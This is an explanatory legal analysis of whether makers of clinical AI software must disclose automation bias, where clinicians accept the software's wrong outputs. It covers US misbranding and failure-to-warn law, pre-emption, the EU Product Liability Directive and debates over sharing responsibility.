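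Companies could respond to the FDA's request for input without addressing automation bias. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's briefing, suggests that an imaging company might describe its use of sensitivity, specificity and false-positive rates, with automated alerts for drift and periodic review by radiologists. These methods could show that the software had deteriorated, but not that radiologists had stopped catching its errors, unless the company also compared their decisions with the software's outputs. The monitoring methods in the FDA's later discussion paper on generative AI have the same gap.

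No single party has all the data for the comparison. The hospital has the clinicians' decisions and the patients' later diagnoses, though another hospital or a cancer registry may also hold follow-up records. The manufacturer knows which version was running and can see patterns across many sites, but it may not have access to the hospital's logs. Crowell & Moring notes that hospitals supplying data have to deal with patient consent, privacy law and licensing.

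The AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but a missed cancer may not come to light for a year or two. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would meet that minimum but lose the evidence before anyone knew the output was wrong.

Better-resourced hospitals can do some of this monitoring themselves. Sandalow and colleagues point out that many rural and poorly funded providers can't, so relying on hospitals would mean that tools are monitored least where staff may have the least time to check them. The UK's National Commission has called for continuous monitoring, but a manufacturer can't do this without access to hospital records. The purchase contract is the practical place to agree on that access, who pays for the audits, how long the hospital keeps the outputs and whether other customers see the results.

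## Does the law oblige manufacturers to disclose automation bias?

No US or EU law explicitly requires a manufacturer to publish how its software affects clinicians when the software's advice is wrong. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it requires manufacturers to enable users to be aware of over-reliance, but that requirement won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. More general laws can still require disclosure, and they contain separate duties to tell the regulator, tell users, and investigate the risk.

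Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier worked example knows from its reader study that clinicians' accuracy falls from 62% to 40% on the cases its software gets wrong. Its label gives only the overall gain of 9.5 points. A radiologist then accepts a false "normal" result, and a patient's lung cancer goes untreated for a year. The manufacturer's likely duties are:

| Duty | US device | US non-device CDS | EU device |
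|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the regulator | Yes, if the fact is material to an application | No | Yes, in the technical documentation |
| Tell users | Probably | Possibly, under negligence and consumer law | Yes, but the law leaves the level of detail open |
| Investigate | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Yes, but no rule prescribes a test with wrong outputs |

### Telling the regulator

A US manufacturer that applies for 510(k) clearance must state that, as far as it knows, its application is truthful and omits no material fact. The 22-point fall is hard to call immaterial if the application relies on the same study to show that the software helps clinicians. The manufacturer's best defence would be that it submitted the results for every case, so the FDA could have calculated the figure itself.

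Patients can't enforce this duty. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars state-law claims that a company defrauded the FDA. Only the government can act on the omission, and only after discovering it.

In the EU, a manufacturer must record known risks in the technical documentation for its notified body, but the body may examine only a sample of the manufacturer's class IIa products.

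### Misbranding

US law prohibits the sale of misbranded devices, including those with false or misleading labelling. Labelling can be misleading if it leaves out facts that are material in light of its claims, or material to what may happen when people use the device in the usual way.

The manufacturer's label arguably fails both tests. On it, the manufacturer claims that the software makes clinicians more accurate but leaves out the cases in which it makes them less accurate. Normal use also leads to 22 extra mistakes in every 1,000 cases. The manufacturer replies that the overall gain already includes those mistakes. That is a fair answer to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but a hospital deciding how to use it needs to know where clinicians need a second check, and the average doesn't show that. The FDA would have a good case but might not win.

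FDA regulations set more specific rules for image-analysis software that helps radiologists find or assess suspicious lesions. They require evidence that the software improves radiologists' performance. The label must summarise the test results and describe situations in which the device may fail. A manufacturer could arguably comply by listing poor image quality and certain groups of patients, without reporting how radiologists perform when the software fails.

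Misbranding doesn't depend on what the manufacturer knew, so a company can't defend a misleading label by saying it never did the analysis. But the FDA would need evidence of the omitted fact, and if the manufacturer hasn't done the analysis, probably nobody has. Patients can't sue for misbranding itself, but they can use the same omission to support a claim under state law.

### Failure to warn

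Failure to warn is the main state-law claim a patient could bring over the missing figure. In general, the patient must show that the manufacturer knew or should have known of a danger and didn't take reasonable care to warn of it, and that this failure caused the injury.

The most useful US precedent is the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a case about hospital ordering software. At 4:34 pm, a surgeon ordered continuous oxygen monitoring for a patient who had just had his gallbladder removed. She chose "once" from a menu, which moved the start to 10:00 the next morning, but the order-entry screen still showed 4:34 pm. The later time appeared on another screen, in the last of 30 orders, and she approved them all without scrolling down. The patient had no continuous monitoring overnight and suffered brain damage.

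The trial judge ruled for Cerner, the software company, but the appeal court sent the design and warning claims to trial by two votes to one. In 2009, another physician had complained that the software postponed a patient's medication until the next day. The complaint mentioned no harm, and Cerner responded by making the start time more noticeable at the physician's hospital. The majority held that this was enough evidence that Cerner knew of the danger. It also held that Cerner's duty to warn extended to the surgeon, not just to the hospital that bought the software. The software's federal certification didn't defeat the design claim, because the plaintiff could rely on industry standards and users' reasonable expectations.

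Boranian (2022), writing on a blog about defending drug and device companies, objects that the hospital had used the software for years without incident. He also warns that courts could end up demanding the safest design conceivable, because programmers can always make software safer. The decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind other courts. It also concerns a misleading screen, whereas a radiologist who accepts a false "normal" result has read the screen correctly.

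Even so, a manufacturer's own study is much stronger evidence of knowledge than one complaint that mentioned no harm. The manufacturer could argue that it has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and that every radiologist knows software makes mistakes. But a radiologist can know that without realising that, when the software is wrong, they make more mistakes than they would without it.

Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which most US states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. The doctrine assumes that the clinician will use the warning to make an independent judgement. That assumption is weak for automation bias, because the bias affects that judgement.

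The doctrine wouldn't help the manufacturer in the example, because it warned nobody. It could help a manufacturer that printed the 62% and 40% figures in its manual, even if the radiologist read them and accepted the false result. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed in Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), wants clearer labels for AI devices. According to the article, the doctrine would still leave much of the risk with physicians.

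### Would a warning have changed the outcome?

Causation may be the hardest thing for a patient to prove. The Fourth Circuit held that an injury can have several causes, and that the plaintiff didn't have to rule out mistakes by the surgeon, nurses or hospital. But she still had to show that the injury wouldn't have happened without Cerner's negligence.

In the worked example, the software accounts for only about 22 of every 60 errors (37%) that clinicians make when its output is wrong. A US plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury, so this statistic alone wouldn't be enough. The patient would need evidence about the individual case, such as the radiologist's testimony that they noticed a shadow but dismissed it because the software labeled the image normal.

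Other products could produce a very different result. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, false "normal" results from the AI raised the miss rate from 2.7% to 33.0%, so the AI accounted for about 92% of the misses. A patient harmed by such a product would have strong statistical evidence, if the study was reliable and matched the circumstances of the case.

A failure-to-warn claim also requires proof that a warning would have prevented the error. If a warning removed half of the software's effect in the worked example, it would prevent only 11 of every 60 errors. Some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, but the manufacturer can challenge that presumption and could cite the experiments in which warnings did little to help.

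Arguing that clinicians ignore warnings could hurt the manufacturer's case, because it gives the patient a reason to claim that the manufacturer should have changed the design instead. The patient might point to a confidence signal, or to software that withholds doubtful outputs, but would have to prove that the alternative was practical and would have prevented the error.

### Federal pre-emption

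Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to the FDA's. A court can treat a failure-to-warn claim as such a requirement and dismiss it, which is called pre-emption. Whether a claim is pre-empted depends largely on how the device reached the market.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a pacemaker cleared through 510(k). The Court reasoned that 510(k) review mainly tests whether a device is equivalent to an older one, and that the FDA's general labelling rules weren't specific to the pacemaker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked claims over a heart catheter that had gone through full premarket approval, in which the FDA reviews the individual product's safety and effectiveness. Patients can still sue over a device approved this way if the state-law duty matches a federal one.

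Most AI devices have been cleared through 510(k), so their manufacturers usually can't rely on *Riegel*. If the software in the example was cleared that way, the patient's failure-to-warn claim would probably survive.

The law is less clear for devices authorised through De Novo, the FDA's route for new types of low- and moderate-risk device. These devices often have to meet "special controls", requirements written for that type of product. According to Medical Economics, a Louisiana court considered in *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024) whether De Novo authorisation could block injury claims. The case didn't directly involve AI, but the same question could arise for products such as the Sepsis ImmunoScore. Its manufacturer could argue that the FDA has already decided how to control over-reliance, and a patient could reply that the manufacturer didn't do what the FDA required.

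### Software that isn't a device

Federal misbranding rules for devices don't apply to non-device CDS, so its developer has no duty under them to give the FDA or users a balanced account of its performance. But the developer can't use device pre-emption as a defence, because it applies only to medical devices. A drug-interaction checker that the FDA has never reviewed could therefore face state-law claims that *Riegel* would block for an approved device.

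The patient may have to establish that software is a "product". Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) notes that most US decisions have suggested computerised information is not a product, but that the Cerner case shows the question is far from settled. This question matters most for strict liability, under which a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. The Cerner plaintiff sued for negligence, and Boranian points out that Virginia doesn't allow strict product liability.

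Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against advertising that misleads by omitting important facts, and states have similar powers. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals generative AI that summarised patients' records, over allegations that it had overstated the product's accuracy. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about the product's limitations and potentially harmful misuse. A regulator could make a similar case against a developer that advertised a 9.5-point gain and hid the 22-point fall, although the advertised gain would be true, unlike the accuracy claims alleged in Texas.

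### Few court decisions

US courts have had few chances to apply these rules to clinical AI. In October 2025, Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that no documented US malpractice case had centered on AI. Private settlements could have gone unreported, and malpractice claims are usually against clinicians, not software companies.

The Alabama Supreme Court came close to the issue in 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (reproduced on FindLaw). Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went for heart screening after his father died of a congenital heart defect. A clinic ran the tests and sent the data to HeartWise, whose software classed his heart ultrasound as normal. The clinic told him he was healthy, but he died of a congenital heart condition 17 days later.

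The ruling covered only the negligence claim, and the developer escaped liability partly because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports only this reason, but Sampson's widow also hadn't alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or that its software used inaccurate rules. One of her own experts blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme designed for people in their fifties.

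The court revived a separate fraud claim over HeartWise's website, because a jury could find that statements on the site had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. The court didn't decide whether the statements were false or had caused his death. A licence that makes doctors responsible for decisions may therefore help a company defend a negligence claim, but it doesn't settle whether the company's advertising was misleading.

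### The EU's new product liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and Covington (2025) notes that it also covers psychological harm. The directive doesn't itself require manufacturers to publish anything, but it makes hiding a known risk more expensive.

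Older products stay under the 1985 directive. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. Clinical software changes often, so the new rules could soon cover some existing products.

#### Defects and warnings

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its labelling, its reasonably foreseeable use and the applicable safety rules, among other things. Nobody can expect software to be right every time, so one false "normal" result wouldn't prove a defect. The patient in the example would have a better argument that the product was unsafe because clinicians foreseeably accept its errors, and the manufacturer neither designed against this nor told hospitals how large the effect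 was.

A warning might not have protected the manufacturer. According to the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. This is stricter than the US learned intermediary doctrine, under which an adequate warning to the clinician can defeat a failure-to-warn claim.

The manufacturer also couldn't reduce its liability to the patient by blaming the radiologist. If a defect and someone else's mistake both contributed to the harm, the manufacturer remains liable to the patient for all of it, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital. It couldn't plausibly argue that scientific knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the problem either, since its own study had found it.

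#### Evidence and presumptions

A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the evidence can include documents that the manufacturer must create by compiling or classifying material it already has. A court could therefore order a manufacturer to sort its reader-study results by whether the software was right, even if it had never done so before.

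US plaintiffs already have broad access to internal documents through discovery. In the Cerner case, discovery produced 32,000 pages, according to the dissent. The EU rules should bring European patients closer to that level of access, though courts will probably allow narrower requests.

The directive also contains presumptions that help the patient. A court must presume that the product is defective if:

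- the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence the court ordered;
- the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.

The second presumption matters most in the example. If a court finds that omitting the figure broke the Medical Device Regulation's rule on disclosing remaining risks, it must presume a defect. From August 2028, a breach of the AI Act's rules on instructions or human oversight could have the same effect.

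Courts must also presume causation if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the patient must still show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. On causation, it would point out that about 38 of every 60 errors would have happened anyway. In the US, the patient has to overcome that statistic. In the EU, once the presumption applies, the manufacturer has to persuade the court that the statistic is enough to rebut it in this patient's case, even though the radiologist's error may have been one of the other 22.

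#### National laws

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Many were running late in September, when Baird (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, and the furthest ahead were Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, which aimed to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven others, including France, Ireland and Austria, had taken first steps but hadn't published a draft.

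Delay matters because a patient generally can't use an EU directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but that may not be enough to create a new presumption or disclosure power. Until a country adopts its law, a patient there may have a weaker claim than one in Hungary over the same software. Once countries have adopted their laws, these should differ little, because the directive generally forbids stricter or looser national rules.

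### Is there a duty to investigate?

Manufacturers have a stronger incentive not to look for risks in some US states than in others. Under Virginia law, which governed the Cerner case, the test is whether the manufacturer "knew or had reason to know" of the danger. That wording doesn't oblige a company to seek out facts it doesn't have. In many other states, the test is what the manufacturer *should* have known, which can include anything reasonable testing would have revealed.

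Under the second standard, a company that ran a reader study but never separately analyzed the cases its software got wrong would be in a weak position, because it already had the data. A company that had never tested clinicians could more easily argue that a new study was too expensive, though a court might ask why it was selling software for clinicians without testing how they used it.

EU law gives manufacturers less reason to stay ignorant. Their duties before sale already cover foreseeable risks, and liability under the new directive doesn't depend on what an individual company knew.

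### Who should be responsible?

Provider groups put most of the responsibility on manufacturers. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups, in October 2026 comments to the FDA on generative AI devices, argued that manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework on 29 October that divides responsibility between physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a customer cover the vendor's legal costs.

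The AMA's strongest argument is that physicians can't check everything the software does. In an AMA example that Bettelheim describes, a system bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check. In November, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when AI harms a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

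One reply is that this protection might encourage physicians to check less, since accountability made people more vigilant in some of the studies Goddard reviewed. The protection could also fail in the cases where automation bias caused the harm. If the instructions tell physicians to verify every output, a vendor could argue that a physician who accepted a wrong one wasn't using the product "as intended", as the protection requires.

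The AMA's case for disclosure is stronger than its case for immunity, because physicians can't allow for an effect nobody has told them about. Disclosure also doesn't require physicians to give up responsibility. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one speaker called for mandatory disclosure by developers and also said physicians are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes.

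Hospitals and physicians agree that developers should do more, but disagree about how much responsibility hospitals should bear. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance, because the inner workings of many systems are hard to inspect. The AMA wants hospitals to be liable too if they require physicians to use a product that then causes harm. That seems fair where a hospital controls how quickly physicians must work and whether they see the output before assessing the case themselves, but less fair if the manufacturer withheld the figures the hospital needed to set those rules.

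#### The manufacturers' case

Manufacturers can argue that they don't control how clinicians use their products. Yeary (2020), writing on the same defence blog as Boranian, compares a hospital's changes to software with a doctor's decision to use a drug in a way its label doesn't cover. On this view, a choice made after sale isn't a defect in the product. The two US cases partly support this argument. In one, the hospital had set the 10:00 default in the Cerner software, and in the other, the clinic had chosen to screen a patient for whom HeartWise's programme was unsuitable.

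The Cerner case also shows the argument's limits. The hospital chose the default time, but Cerner built the screen that kept displaying the wrong time, and the hospital couldn't change it. Similarly, a hospital may decide how long radiologists have for each scan, but the manufacturer usually decides how the software presents a "normal" result.

The industry's own comments to the FDA support at least some investigation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts that user reliance and human oversight are relevant to identifying hazards, validating a product and monitoring it after sale. It objects to using them to decide a device's legal class or route to market. It also warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories could lead companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risk.

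That is a reasonable objection to automatic penalties for high reliance, but not to measuring or disclosing it. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring burdens that ignore a product's actual risk. But a manufacturer that relies on clinicians to catch its product's errors can't show that the actual risk is low without a measurement of how often clinicians accept those errors.

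#### Warnings and blame

Some critics worry that disclosure will only move blame onto clinicians. They fear that a manufacturer will print a warning, clinicians will keep making the same mistakes, and the company's lawyers will cite the warning in court. Srivastava told Medical Economics that a physician could be negligent for not using AI and careless for relying on it too much. In focus groups held by Gerke's team, 18 US and EU surgeons generally accepted that they would remain responsible when using AI, and most doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability without a clear defect.

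This criticism is persuasive against a generic warning, especially in US states where a warning to the clinician satisfies the manufacturer's duty. It is weaker against specific figures given to a hospital before it buys the software, because the hospital can act on them without relying on each clinician to remember a warning. But if the hospital did nothing, a patient's lawyer could use the same figures against it.

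In the UK, respondents to the National Commission's call for evidence favoured sharing responsibility. One public body proposed that manufacturers be responsible for making systems transparent, usable and robust in real clinical conditions, healthcare providers for safe deployment, and clinicians for their own judgement (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*).

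That division is sensible, but it doesn't settle who is at fault when the software makes a clinician's judgement worse. In the example patient's case, fault would depend on what each party knew. The manufacturer knew about the 22-point fall and left it off the label. The radiologist had no way of knowing about it, and neither did the hospital unless it had asked.
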